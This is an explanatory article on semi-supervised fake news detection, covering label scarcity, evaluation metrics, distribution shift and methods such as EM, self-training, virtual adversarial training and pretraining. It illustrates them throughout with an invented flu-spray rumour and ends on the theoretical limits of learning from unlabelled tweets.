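# Semi-supervised fake news detection: learning from unlabelled tweets when labels are scarce

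## The task and the shortage of labels

Fake news detection is the use of software to judge whether a news article or social media post is false. Most detectors are classifiers, which learn from examples that people have already labelled as fake or genuine and then sort new posts into the same two categories. Labelling takes time and money, and a story that broke an hour ago usually has no labelled examples, though there may already be thousands of unlabelled posts about it.

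Semi-supervised learning trains one classifier on a small set of labelled posts, which someone has marked as fake or genuine, and a large pool of unlabelled ones. One claim for this approach, made in the 2021 paper on the detector Cross-SEAN, is that unlabelled tweets teach a classifier how people write tweets. It is much less clear whether this helps with false claims about new events that are missing from the labelled data, where a detector would be most useful.

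### What a detector predicts

The classifier takes a post and outputs a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the post is fake. Whoever runs the detector picks the threshold for acting on a post. A platform that hides posts automatically might act only above 0.9, while a newsroom looking for things to check might start at 0.3. During training, the program adjusts its internal weights until its outputs are close to 1 for posts labelled fake and close to 0 for the rest. Strictly speaking, the number therefore estimates how likely the people who labelled the training data would have been to call the post fake, and those people have meant different things by the word.

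Zhou and Zafarani (2018), in *A Survey of Fake News*, distinguish fake news from related terms by whether a statement is false, whether its author meant to mislead, and whether it is news. They define misinformation as false information, whatever the intent, and disinformation as false information meant to mislead. They define fake news broadly as false news, where "news" includes posts and claims as well as articles, and narrowly as intentionally false news from a news outlet. Dogo (2023), in *Exploring text representations for online misinformation*, instead reserves "misinformation" for falsehoods shared without malice, and reports no firm consensus on the terms. Datasets seldom record intent, so in practice "fake" mostly means false.

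*Detection and Resolution of Rumours in Social Media* (Zubiaga, Aker and colleagues, 2017) defines a rumour as information that is unverified when it is posted, so a rumour, unlike fake news, may turn out to be true. Many studies nevertheless use the two terms interchangeably, as *Fake News Detection Through Graph-based Neural Networks* (2023) points out. PHEME, a widely used collection of Twitter conversations about nine news events, has 1,067 conversations about true rumours, 639 about false ones and 704 about rumours that stayed unverified, according to *Estimating predictive uncertainty for rumour verification models* (2020). A classifier trained on PHEME to detect rumours will therefore flag many true statements.

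*Yesterday's News* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2024) found that some other datasets count satire and propaganda as misinformation, while others exclude them. Some label single claims, some label whole articles, and some label publishers, so that every article from an unreliable site counts as unreliable. Thibault, Curtis and colleagues (2024) brought together 75 datasets in *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation*. Each study had its own criteria for truth, so they had to reduce the labels to four categories: true, false, mixed and unknown.

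### Why labels are scarce

There are few professional fact-checkers, and their number is falling. The Duke Reporters' Lab's *2026 census* (Ryan, 2026) counted 437 active fact-checking projects worldwide, down from a peak of 464 in 2024. In the International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026), 76% of organisations surveyed described their finances as vulnerable or in crisis.

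Researchers can hire their own fact-checkers, but this is expensive. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* paid six professionals US$10 an article, because verdicts were needed within a day or so of publication and established fact-checking sites might never cover the articles. At that rate, one opinion on each of 10,000 posts would cost US$100,000.

Labelling an article reliably may also take more than one fact-checker. Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, had three professional fact-checkers research 207 articles that Facebook's algorithms had flagged for checking. All three gave the same rating (true, misleading, false or can't tell) to 49.3% of the articles, and each gave a different rating to 8.7%. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect,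 was 0.38. The checkers agreed less on politics than on other subjects.

The same study offers a cheaper way to label articles. The average rating from a politically balanced group of eight laypeople, who saw only the headline, the opening lines and the publisher's name, agreed with the professionals' ratings about as well as the professionals agreed with one another. This method helps less when a story is so new that the facts are still unsettled, and the laypeople did markedly worse on articles that had split the experts.

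The shortage is worst for new events because the facts needed to judge a rumour may not exist yet. In *Analysing How People Orient to and Spread Rumours in Social Media*, Zubiaga, Liakata and colleagues (2016), who built PHEME, collected tweets as events unfolded, but their journalists labelled them only after a consensus on the facts had emerged. They found that the median true rumour took about 2 hours to resolve and the median false one more than 14. The first labels for a new event are therefore likely to be for true rumours, while examples of false rumours, which the classifier is supposed to catch, take longer to become available.

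### One rumour, hour by hour

Suppose someone posts on X at 9:00 on a Monday: "Pharmacies are pulling the new kids' flu spray. It causes seizures and nobody is reporting it." The spray and the rumour are invented. Except in the last row, the delays in the table are medians that researchers measured on X.

| Time | What a researcher could collect | Labels for this rumour |
|---|---|---|
| Mon 9:00 | The text and the account's history | None |
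| Mon 9:06 | Replies that dispute the post | None, only opinions |
| Mon 10:00 | A growing pool of posts that repeat, doubt or mock the claim | None |
| Mon 19:24 | A first Community Note | One volunteer's note, still without a verdict |
| Tue 02:36 | Other volunteers' ratings of the note | A verdict on the note, if it gets one |
| Wed | A professional fact-check | "False", for the claim |

The six-minute figure comes from *Fact-Checking Comments Precede Community Notes to Misleading Posts on X* (2025). In Community Notes, X's volunteer programme, users write corrections and rate one another's, and readers see a note only after enough raters find it helpful. Wu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Crowd*, timed 30,791 notes on health posts and found a median of 10.4 hours from post to first note, then 7.2 more to a first verdict. These figures make the system look faster than it is,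 since 87.9% of the notes never got a verdict and posts that nobody annotated are not counted. According to *Needs More Ratings* (2026), roughly 80% of a post's engagement has historically happened by the time a note appears.

Language models have begun to shorten the wait. The system in *Better with Experience* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) searches the web and drafts a note on a flagged health post in under two minutes on average. A judge built on a language model rated its notes above the human ones in 89.6% of cases. But a verdict from such a system is a pseudo-label, because it comes from a model rather than a person. It also depends on what is on the web at 9:02, when there may be nothing about the flu spray.

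At 10:00, a classifier could learn from labelled posts about older stories, such as earlier vaccine scares, and from a fast-growing pool of unlabelled posts about this story.

Wednesday's fact-check labels only the claim. Someone still has to decide which of the thousands of posts assert the claim and which deny it or joke about it before the posts can be used as training data.

### Four signals

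Zhou and Zafarani sort detection methods by the evidence they use. A detector can examine a post's wording or compare its claim with outside evidence, such as a medicines regulator's list of recalls. It can also consider the age of the account and any record of posting hoaxes. Finally, it can analyse how the post spreads, including who reshares it, how fast, and the shape of the resulting cascade.

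Wording is a practical signal because it is available for every post as soon as it is published, even if the account has no history. It also has some theoretical support. Forensic psychologists have long held that accounts of real experience differ in style from invented ones, though Zhou and Zafarani note that this work concerned deceptive statements and testimony, not news.

The flu spray example shows that wording is weak evidence, since a true recall notice could read almost the same. In a study by Thibault and colleagues, eight human experts and an AI annotator reviewed samples from 29 datasets of short claims, and all of them judged that at least half the claims could not be assessed without searching for evidence. A text-only classifier that scores well on such data must be picking up something other than truth, perhaps tone, topic or an accident of how the dataset was put together.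 The methods in the following sections still rely mainly on wording and only occasionally add other signals.

### Kinds of supervision

Supervised learning uses only labelled data. Semi-supervised learning also uses unlabelled posts, which help only if the similarities between posts help predict their labels. Weakly supervised learning uses proxy labels, which are easy to collect but noisy because they come from something other than the post's content, such as its publisher's reputation. Self-supervised learning needs no human labels, because the model trains by predicting a hidden word in a post and correcting itself against the original. Language models gain most of their general ability with text this way. One detector may combine several of these methods, for instance by adapting a self-supervised language model to tweets and then training it on a few hundred labelled ones.

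### Precision, recall and F1

Take 1,000 posts about the flu spray, of which 100 are fake, and a detector that flags 90 of them.

| | Flagged as fake | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Fake (100) | 60 | 40 |
| Genuine (900) | 30 | 870 |

Precision is the share of flagged posts that really are fake, 60/90 or 0.67. Recall is the share of fake posts that the detector caught, 60/100 or 0.60. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

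F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.63

F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is low if either is low, so a detector cannot get a good F1 by flagging everything. Accuracy, the share of all posts it classifies correctly, is 0.93 in this example, but that overstates the detector's performance because a program that never flagged anything would still get 0.90. *VRoC* (2021) reports macro-F1 alongside accuracy for this reason. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for each class. In the example, these are 0.63 for fake and 0.96 for genuine, so macro-F1 is 0.80.

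F1 can also mislead, because it depends on how common fake posts are. If the same detector is tested on 500 fake and 500 genuine posts, its F1 for fake posts rises from 0.63 to 0.73, even though its error rate on each kind is unchanged. Verhoeven and colleagues therefore prefer the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is less sensitive to the proportion of fake posts. It is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect classification.

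### When the data change

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model trained on and the data it meets in use. It comes in two forms.

In one kind of shift, the topics and words change but the link between wording and truth stays the same. The flu spray's brand name may be absent from the vaccine posts used to train a detector, but if "nobody is reporting it" was a sign of a false post before, it still is. Statisticians call this covariate shift, in which the distribution of texts, P(x), changes but the probability of a label given a text, P(y|x), does not. Zubiaga and colleagues expect it in rumours that emerge with breaking news, which bring new names and vocabulary, and much less in long-standing rumours, for which old data are still useful.

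In the other form, P(y|x) itself changes, so the same words can indicate a different label. If the maker of the flu spray recalls a batch in March over a faulty nozzle, the claim "Pharmacies are pulling the kids' flu spray", which was false in January, becomes true. The way a dataset is built can create a similar problem. In TruthSeeker2023, a collection of tweets, Thibault and colleagues found that those containing "vaccines" or "pfizer" were consistently labelled "false". A model that learned that rule would misjudge every accurate tweet about vaccines in other data. More unlabelled posts can expose a model to new vocabulary, but on their own they cannot show that familiar words now indicate the opposite label.

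How much either shift hurts performance depends on how the model is tested. In the most common method, in-dataset evaluation, researchers shuffle one collection, train the model on most of it, and test on the rest. Posts about the same event then end up in both the training and test sets, so a model can score well by recognising the event. Leave-one-event-out testing prevents this. On PHEME, it means training on eight events, testing on the ninth, and repeating until each event has been the test set once. *All-in-one* (2018) describes it as harder but closer to the real task of verifying unseen rumours. In *Interpretable Rumor Detection in Microblogs by Attending to User Interactions* (2020), one model's F-score on PHEME was 77.4 out of 100 with a random split, and 37.5 points lower when the split was by event.

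Part of that gap is peculiar to PHEME. Some of its events consist of a single rumour, such as the hoax that the footballer Michael Essien had Ebola, so knowing the event reveals the label. Verhoeven and colleagues found no such gap when they trained a model on news articles that did not mention COVID-19 and tested it on articles that did. MCC was 0.43 on held-out articles that did not mention COVID-19 and 0.46 on those that did. It fell by 0.10 when they held out publishers instead, and by 0.37 when they held out right-leaning publishers. However, each article took its label from its publisher, and established publishers wrote about the pandemic much as they had written about everything else. The result shows that new vocabulary does not necessarily make a classifier worse, but it is weaker evidence about tweets from unfamiliar accounts, where the label depends on the claim.

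Cross-dataset evaluation trains on one collection and tests on another that different people gathered separately. It exposes shortcuts that a random split hides. On the rumour collections Twitter15 and Twitter16, for example, Thibault and colleagues report F1 above 80% for a simple classifier that saw only the first three digits of each tweet's ID number, which encode when the user posted it. This shortcut does not work on other data. But a poor cross-dataset score can also have other causes. If the first collection counts satire as fake and the second does not, the detector will be marked wrong for labelling satire as fake, even if the topics and the writing are the same.

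## How text classifiers learned from unlabelled documents, 2000 to 2020

Fake news researchers took their semi-supervised methods from work on other kinds of text, mainly newsgroup messages, university web pages and film reviews. In those tasks, a person can usually tell the label from the text alone. A message about ice hockey belongs in the hockey group, and a review that calls a film dreadful is negative. Readers can't judge whether a post is true in the same way, so methods that work on film reviews may not work on rumours.

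### Naive Bayes with expectation-maximisation

Unlabelled documents can help a classifier because they show which words occur together. *Text Classification from Labeled and Unlabeled Documents using EM* (Nigam, McCallum and colleagues, 2000) gives the example of a class in which "homework" is common. If many unlabelled documents containing "homework" also contain "lecture", then "lecture" is probably a sign of that class too, even if it appears in no labelled document.

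Nigam and colleagues used a naive Bayes classifier, which estimates how often each word occurs in each class and multiplies these frequencies to score a new document. It is "naive" because it treats words as independent of one another once the class is known. They combined it with expectation-maximisation (EM), an older statistical procedure for data with missing values, and treated the unknown labels as the missing values.

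1. Train naive Bayes on the labelled documents alone.
2. Use it to estimate the probability of each class for every unlabelled document (the expectation step).
3. Retrain on all the documents, splitting each unlabelled one between the classes. A post with a 0.7 probability of being fake adds 0.7 of each of its words to the fake counts and 0.3 to the genuine counts (the maximisation step).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

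No round can lower the following quantity, where θ stands for the word frequencies and class proportions, d for a document, y for its label and c for each possible class:

log P(θ) + Σ over labelled d of log [P(y) P(d|y)] + Σ over unlabelled d of log [Σ over c of P(c) P(d|c)]

The last sum measures how well the model fits the words in the unlabelled documents, but not whether its two classes still correspond to fake and genuine.

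A small invented example shows a new word gaining weight. Each post is cut down to two informative words.

| Post | Label |
|---|---|
| hiding truth | Fake |
| regulator confirms | Genuine |
| hiding seizures | None |
| truth seizures | None |
| regulator batch | None |
| confirms batch | None |

There are six different words. Naive Bayes adds one to every word count, so a word missing from a class doesn't get a probability of zero. After training on the two labelled posts, the probability of "hiding" is (1 + 1)/(2 + 6) = 0.25 in fake posts and 1/8 = 0.125 in genuine ones. For "seizures" it is 0.125 in both, so a post containing only that word gets a 0.50 probability of being fake.

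"Hiding seizures" and "truth seizures" both get a fake probability of 0.67, entirely because of "hiding" and "truth". In the retraining step, the two posts together add 1.33 occurrences of "seizures" to the fake counts and 0.67 to the genuine counts. The word's probability is now 2.33/12 = 0.19 in fake posts and 1.67/12 = 0.14 in genuine ones, which raises the one-word post to 0.58. Further rounds raise it to 0.62 and 0.64 before it settles at 0.66, even though no labelled post contains the word.

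The same arithmetic can also make a true post look more likely to be fake. Suppose the medicines regulator issues a real warning, "regulator seizures". The classifier gave it a 0.33 probability of being fake before EM and gives it 0.45 afterwards. The new word, "seizures", now counts as evidence of falsehood because of the posts it happened to appear in.

The gains on real text were large when labels were few. One test was to sort messages into 20 newsgroups, with the most recent fifth of each group held back for testing. With 300 labelled messages, naive Bayes got 52% right, and adding 10,000 unlabelled messages raised that to 66%. Reaching 70% took 2,000 labelled messages alone, or 600 with the unlabelled ones added. With 5,500 labelled messages, the unlabelled ones raised accuracy only from 76% to 78%.

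In one run of EM on university web pages, the only labelled course page described an artificial intelligence course at Dartmouth, so the words most predictive of a course page at first included "artificial", "dartmouth" and "prolog". After two rounds on 2,500 unlabelled pages, they included "lecture", "homework" and "exam". Accuracy across the four types of page rose from 50% to 71% by the time EM converged.

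With 240 labelled web pages, however, EM lowered accuracy from 81% to 79%. The unlabelled pages had 91% of the weight in training, and Nigam and colleagues suspect that the groupings that best explained the words on those pages did not quite match the four page types. To correct this, they multiplied every count from an unlabelled page by a factor between 0 and 1, chosen by checking accuracy on the labelled pages. This cut the unlabelled pages' share of the weight to 5% and raised accuracy to 82%, which is not significantly different from the 81% achieved without them.

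A third test is closer to fake news detection because one of its two classes was a catch-all, like genuine posts, which can be about any subject. The classifier had to separate Reuters articles on one topic, such as shipping, from articles on 89 others. Basic EM lowered the shipping score (the value at which precision equals recall) from 44.3 to 34.1, since no single set of word frequencies describes 89 topics. Allowing several sets for the catch-all class raised the score to 52.5, but the same model scored 51.2 with labelled articles alone, so most of the improvement came from changing the model rather than from the unlabelled articles. On company acquisitions, the unlabelled articles added nearly ten points.

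### Self-training

Self-training is older and simpler. Chapelle, Schölkopf and Zien (2006), in *Semi-Supervised Learning*, trace it to the 1960s. It works with any classifier:

1. Train on the labelled posts.
2. Predict a label for every unlabelled post.
3. Keep the predictions whose probability exceeds a threshold, such as 0.95, and treat them as labels.
4. Retrain on the enlarged set, and repeat.

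EM gives every unlabelled post a fractional label. Self-training gives some posts a full label and leaves out the rest for the time being.

It isn't obvious why self-training should work. As Chapelle and colleagues point out, if a classifier is trained only to make as few mistakes as possible on its training set, adding its own pseudo-labels changes nothing, because they already match its predictions. The unlabelled posts affect the classifier only if its training also depends on something besides the number of mistakes. A support vector machine, for example, places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest training points, so adding pseudo-labelled posts pushes the boundary away from them. For other classifiers, Chapelle and colleagues found it unclear what self-training was doing.

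Self-training can reinforce its own mistakes because no one checks the pseudo-labels against the facts. Suppose a model trained on 200 labelled posts assigns 1,000 pseudo-labels in the first round, and 90% of them are right. That adds 100 wrong labels to a training set with only 200 human ones. Because these errors all come from one model, they tend to resemble one another, which makes them more harmful than random errors. Say 60 of them are genuine warnings about seizures that the model marked as fake. The retrained model now has 60 more examples that link "seizures" with false posts. It scores the remaining warnings as even more likely to be fake, so more of them pass the threshold and enter the next round with the wrong label.

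A higher threshold helps only if a high score means a low risk of error. With naive Bayes it often doesn't, because the classifier counts related words as separate pieces of evidence, which pushes its probabilities towards 0 and 1. Nigam and colleagues suspect that this overconfidence is why accuracy fell when they added a small number of unlabelled messages to a small labelled set. For breaking news, a strict threshold also mostly selects posts that resemble the labelled ones, so they add the least information about a new story.

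### Virtual adversarial training

Consistency training penalises a model for changing its prediction when a post is changed slightly. The penalty applies whatever the original prediction was, so the method doesn't need pseudo-labels. Virtual adversarial training (VAT) picks the small change that alters the prediction most. *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* (Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow, 2016) brought the technique from images to text.

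Words can't be changed by tiny amounts the way a pixel's brightness can, so Miyato and colleagues changed the word embeddings instead. These are the lists of numbers (256 or 512 per word in their experiments) that a neural network uses to represent words. The altered embeddings don't correspond to actual words. The researchers also rescaled the embeddings to a standard size, because training could otherwise have avoided the penalty by making them so large that the change no longer mattered.

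Let x be the embeddings of a post, p(y|x) the model's prediction and r the change. For N posts, labelled and unlabelled together, the VAT loss is

L = (1/N) Σ KL[p(y|x) ‖ p(y|x + r)]

where r is the change of length at most ε that makes the KL term largest. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

KL[p ‖ q] = Σ over y of p(y) ln(p(y)/q(y))

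Training minimises this loss together with the ordinary loss on the labelled posts. It holds the original prediction fixed and adjusts the weights to bring the altered prediction closer to it.

A post of 20 words with 256 numbers each has 5,120 numbers that could change, so trying every possible r is out of the question. VAT uses a shortcut:

1. Add a tiny random change d to x.
2. Calculate the gradient g of the divergence at x + d, which is the direction in which the divergence grows fastest.
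3. Set r = εg/‖g‖, a step of length ε in that direction.

The random start is necessary because the divergence is at its minimum of zero at x itself, so the gradient there is also zero. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017) report in *Virtual Adversarial Training* that the calculation needs at most two forward and two backward passes through the network.

If the model rates a post 0.90 likely to be fake and r moves the prediction to 0.60, the penalty is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.4), or about 0.23 nats (a nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms). If r moves it only to 0.88, the penalty is about 0.002, less than a hundredth as much. Over many posts, this pushes the boundary between fake and genuine away from places where posts are common. But VAT penalises only changes in the prediction, so a prediction that stays at 0.90 incurs no penalty even if the post is genuine.

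On IMDB film reviews, with 25,000 labelled and 50,000 unlabelled, virtual adversarial training cut the error rate from 7.39% to 5.91%. Random changes to the embeddings cut it only to 6.78%, so choosing the worst direction mattered. A version that used only labelled reviews, and used the change that most reduced the probability of the correct label, reached 6.21%, so most of the improvement did not depend on applying the penalty to unlabelled reviews.

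VAT did worse on short texts. The 9,596 labelled snippets from Rotten Tomatoes averaged 20 words, about the length of a tweet. The unlabelled pool was 7.9 million Amazon reviews, from which Miyato and colleagues used only the short ones. VAT raised the error rate from 17.9% to 19.1%. Miyato and colleagues suggest that the labelled snippets were too few and too short, so the penalty on unlabelled text outweighed the loss on labelled text and training favoured stable predictions over correct ones. Another possible reason is that the two sets came from different websites. Combining VAT with the version that uses labels reduced the error rate to 16.6%. Cross-SEAN later used VAT on tweets.

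### Back-translation and MixText

Back-translation produces a readable paraphrase of a post by translating it into another language, such as German, and then back into English. "Pharmacies are pulling the new kids' flu spray" might become "Pharmacies are withdrawing the new flu spray for children". A consistency loss then penalises the model if its predictions for the two versions differ.

Consistency training with back-translation works well if the label depends on meaning, but it can make the classifier worse if the label depends on writing style. Translation programs tend to correct spelling, replace slang and smooth out odd punctuation, so a model trained to give the original and the back-translated text the same score learns to ignore those features. This makes the method risky for a detector that is meant to learn about style from unlabelled tweets.

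MixText, a method from 2020, combines back-translation with pseudo-labels and adds a way of blending posts:

1. Make back-translated versions of each unlabelled post.
2. Average the model's predictions for the original and the new versions, and sharpen the result, which means moving it closer to 0 or 1.
3. Pair posts at random, whether labelled or not, and pass both through the lower layers of a language model.
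4. Blend the two sets of internal values in some proportion, and pass the blend through the remaining layers.
5. Train the model to output the same blend of the two labels.

Suppose the averaged prediction for an unlabelled post is 0.80. A common way to sharpen it is to square both probabilities and rescale them to sum to 1, which gives 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04) = 0.94. If this post makes up a quarter of a blend and a labelled genuine post makes up the rest, the target is 0.25 × 0.94 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.24. Blending gives the model an almost endless supply of intermediate examples, and its predictions have to change gradually from one post to another, which makes it harder to memorise a few dozen labelled posts. But if the guess in step 2 is wrong, the error carries over into every blend that contains the post.

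### Pretraining on unlabelled text

The most widely used way to learn from unlabelled text is to train a language model on it first and introduce labels such as fake and genuine only at the end. Before they applied VAT, Miyato and colleagues trained a language model to predict the next word in both the labelled and the unlabelled reviews, then started the classifier from that model's weights instead of random ones. They report that this was very effective on every dataset they tried. Their 7.39% baseline on IMDB already includes this step, so VAT's gain is in addition to what the network had learned from the same unlabelled reviews.

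BERT, which Google released in 2018, learned from unlabelled text on a much larger scale than earlier models, by predicting hidden words in books and Wikipedia. Anyone could then fine-tune it on a small labelled set. Continued pretraining adds a stage before fine-tuning, in which the model trains on unlabelled text from the target domain, such as tweets.

Predicting words teaches a model which words can replace one another, but a classifier may need to tell those words apart. "Good" and "bad" fit into the same sentences, and after pretraining alone "bad" was the third-closest word to "good" in the IMDB model. After VAT it fell to 21st. Pretraining can also place "safe" close to "unsafe" in posts about the flu spray. It still carries less risk than EM or self-training, because the model learns which posts are fake only from the labelled examples, not from guessed labels.

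### What the methods assume

All these methods use unlabelled posts to learn about P(x), the distribution of texts, but a detector needs P(y|x), the probability of a label given a text. According to Chapelle and colleagues, unlabelled data can help only if knowing P(x) is useful for inferring P(y|x), and they describe several ways it could be.

One assumption, smoothness, is that similar posts in a dense region of the data should share a label. VAT, back-translation and MixText all depend on some version of it. It can fail for rumours that differ by a single word. "Pharmacies are pulling the spray" and "Pharmacies are not pulling the spray" are close together in most representations of text, but at most one is true.

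The cluster assumption is that posts in the same cluster probably belong to the same class. Equivalently, the boundary between classes runs through a sparse region, since a boundary through a dense one would cut a cluster in two. Chapelle and colleagues illustrate this with handwritten digits. A shape between a 0 and a 1 would look like a very elongated zero, which people seldom write, so a boundary there passes through few real examples.

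The standard semi-supervised setting also requires the labelled and unlabelled posts to come from the same distribution. This condition fails as soon as news breaks, because the labelled posts are about old events and the unlabelled posts are about a new one.

Posts about events form clusters, usually by topic. For example, an invented pool of 1,000 posts, half about the flu spray and half about a flood, would probably split into those two topics.

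| | False | Genuine |
|---|---|---|
| Flu spray | 300 | 200 |
| Flood | 200 | 300 |

The two topics share few words, so there is a wide gap between the clusters. If fact-checkers have labelled two false posts about the spray and two genuine ones about the flood, a boundary through the gap classifies all four correctly, splits no cluster and gives stable predictions under small changes. Any method that places the boundary in a sparse region will put it there. But this boundary classifies every post about the spray as fake and every post about the flood as genuine, which is correct for 60% of posts.

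Suppose that some feature of the wording, perhaps phrases like "nobody is reporting it", correctly classifies 70% of posts on either topic. A boundary based on that feature would be better, but it has to run through the middle of both clusters, where posts are densest and VAT's penalty is highest. A larger pool of unlabelled posts makes the gap between topics clearer and pushes training further towards the worse boundary. If a story about a bridge collapse then breaks, the detector will classify its posts by whether their vocabulary is closer to that of the flu spray posts or the flood posts.

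Even when each class forms its own cluster, the sparsest point may be the wrong place to divide them. In *Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help?*, Ben-David, Lu and Pál (2008) drew a bell curve for each class, one wider than the other. Dividing the data at the lowest point between the peaks produced about a quarter more errors than dividing it at the best boundary, where the curves crossed. In another example, the curves overlapped so much that their sum had a single peak, and the best boundary lay at that peak, where the data was densest.

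### How more data can make a model worse

More labelled data seldom hurts a classifier, so the losses from unlabelled data that Nigam and colleagues saw need an explanation. Cozman et al. (2003), in *Semi-Supervised Learning of Mixture Models*, showed that unlabelled data can raise the error rate even where additional labelled data would lower it. Fabio Cozman and Ira Cohen work through the mathematics in a chapter of the book edited by Chapelle and colleagues. It concerns generative models such as naive Bayes, which describe how each class produces its data. If λ is the share of the data that has labels, then as the data grow, training settles on the θ that maximises

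λ E[log P(x, y|θ)] + (1 − λ) E[log P(x|θ)]

where E is the average over the true distribution. The first term rewards a good account of inputs and labels together, and the second rewards a good account of the inputs alone. If the model can represent the true distribution exactly, the same θ maximises both, and unlabelled data only make the estimates more precise. If it can't, the two terms may favour different values of θ. When nearly all the data are unlabelled, the second term wins.

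Cozman and Cohen give a fictitious example in which the task is to predict a baby's sex from whether the mother craved chocolate and how much weight she gained. The baby's sex affects the craving, and the craving alone affects the weight gain. The best possible rule uses only the craving and is wrong 15% of the time. Naive Bayes wrongly assumes that craving and weight gain are unrelated once the sex is known, but with labelled data it still arrives at the best rule.

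With a huge unlabelled pool, the naive Bayes classifier changes its prediction for one group, mothers who craved chocolate but gained little weight, and the error rate rises to 22%. In the pool, craving and weight gain are clearly correlated. Naive Bayes can account for a correlation only through the baby's sex, so EM shifts its estimates until "boy" and "girl" explain this one. The estimated probability that a mother carrying a girl gains little weight rises from 0.60, which is correct, to 0.78.

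The same thing can happen with the flu spray and the flood. "Spray" and "pharmacies" occur together because of the topic, but a naive Bayes detector has no variable for topic, only the classes fake and genuine. With enough unlabelled posts, those two classes will represent whatever correlations are strongest. This also explains why Nigam and colleagues saw gains with four labelled web pages and a loss with 240. A classifier with very few labels is so poor that even training towards the wrong target improves it, whereas one with plenty of labels has more accuracy to lose.

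### Limits on what anyone can guarantee

Ben-David and colleagues studied how much benefit unlabelled data can guarantee in the best case, where the learner knows P(x) perfectly, as if it had an infinite pool of unlabelled examples. They asked how many labelled examples the learner would need to reach a given accuracy, whatever the labels turned out to be. For simple tasks on smooth distributions, such as finding a threshold on a line, they proved that knowing P(x) reduces this number by at most a constant factor, such as 2. They conjectured that something similar holds for other tasks. A larger benefit requires strong assumptions about how labels relate to the structure of the data, and those assumptions are hard to check with only a few labels.

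This is a worst-case result that makes no assumption about the labels, although nobody expects labels to be arbitrary. Singh et al. (2008), in *Unlabeled Data*, looked for conditions under which unlabelled data help, so their findings are compatible with it. They identified large classes of problems in which semi-supervised learning does significantly better than supervised learning with a limited amount of data. Göpfert, Ben-David and colleagues (2019), in *When can unlabeled data improve the learning rate?*, still described the conditions for an improvement as not fully understood.

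Using unlabelled posts to train a fake news detector is therefore justified only if there is reason to believe that the way people write is related to whether what they write is true.

### Whether truth leaves a trace in the text

Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, proposed a way to judge in advance whether unlabelled data can help a classifier, by asking whether the label causes the input or the reverse. When a person writes the digit 7, the intention to write a 7 produces the image. A program that recognises digits infers the cause from its effect, which they call anticausal prediction. Images of 7s resemble one another because they share a cause, so unlabelled images contain information about the classes.

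In causal prediction, the input causes the label. Schölkopf and colleagues assume that the distribution of inputs, P(x), contains no information about the mechanism that turns an input into a label, P(y|x). More unlabelled inputs then improve only the estimate of P(x), which makes semi-supervised learning "pointless". They present this as a hypothesis, without proof, and support it with a meta-analysis of results from three earlier studies. The review *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) draws the same conclusion a decade later.

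In *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters*, Jin, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) applied the argument to language. Predicting the sentiment of a review is anticausal, because the reviewer's opinion came first and shaped the words. Tagging parts of speech is causal, because a linguist adds the tags to a text that already exists. For some tasks, the direction depends on how the labels are collected. Predicting intent is anticausal if writers state their intent before they write, but causal if other people read the text and guess the intent. Jin and colleagues found that more than 100 published results on semi-supervised learning were consistent with this classification.

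By that rule most fake news detection is causal, since fact-checkers label posts that already exist. A deeper reason is that a rumour's truth depends on the state of the world as well as on what the post asserts. *Semi-Supervised Learning, Causality and the Conditional Cluster Assumption* (2019) writes the causal case as Y := f(X, N), where the label Y depends on the input X and on independent noise N. For the rumour "The spray causes seizures", X is the post and N corresponds to what the spray does to children. Another million posts repeating the claim would show how people phrase it and how far it has spread, but the spray's effects don't depend on those posts.

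The argument doesn't fit rumours perfectly, because what people write depends partly on what has happened. A real recall prompts posts about it, so the same event influences both the text and the label. Schölkopf and colleagues explicitly exclude such hidden common causes. Eyewitnesses' posts may also differ in their details from invented ones, and a classifier could learn to detect those differences.

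Someone who invents a story knows that it is false before writing it, and may choose more alarming words as a result. Falsity, or at least the intent to deceive, then comes before the text, so predicting falsity from the text is anticausal. The same is true of satire, and of datasets that label every article by its publisher, because the publisher's identity and house style come before the article. Unlabelled text should help most in these cases, though with publisher labels the classifier may be getting better at recognising publishers rather than false stories. It should help least when people repeat a false claim in good faith, which is common when a story has just broken.

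Unlabelled posts can help in two ways even when the task is purely causal. First, a model trained on a limited number of posts tends to fit best the kinds of post that were common among them, as Schölkopf and colleagues note, so it may need adjusting when new posts are different. Unlabelled posts show how the new ones differ. Second, a language model can learn from unlabelled text that "pulling" and "withdrawing" can mean the same thing, and then needs fewer labelled examples of each. Both benefits can help a classifier apply what it has learned to unfamiliar wording, but neither shows whether a new claim is true.

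Causal tasks should have one advantage, that P(y|x) stays the same when P(x) changes. A spelling rule, for instance, stays the same when people write about new subjects. Rumour detection lacks even this advantage if the facts change, as they would after a real recall of the flu spray.

### Unlabelled examples from the wrong classes

Most experiments up to 2018 could not have revealed problems caused by a mismatch between labelled and unlabelled data, because researchers made the unlabelled set by hiding most of the labels in a fully labelled dataset. Both sets therefore came from the same source. *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms* (Oliver, Odena and colleagues, 2018) tested what happens when the two sets don't match. It used images, and no comparable experiment on text was as influential.

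Oliver and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise six kinds of animal from 400 labelled pictures of each. The unlabelled pictures came from four classes, and the researchers varied how many of those classes were among the six animals, down to none. The semi-supervised methods got worse as the overlap shrank, and with enough mismatch they did worse than a model that used no unlabelled pictures. The researchers did not retune the methods for each level of overlap, and they note that doing so might have narrowed the gap.

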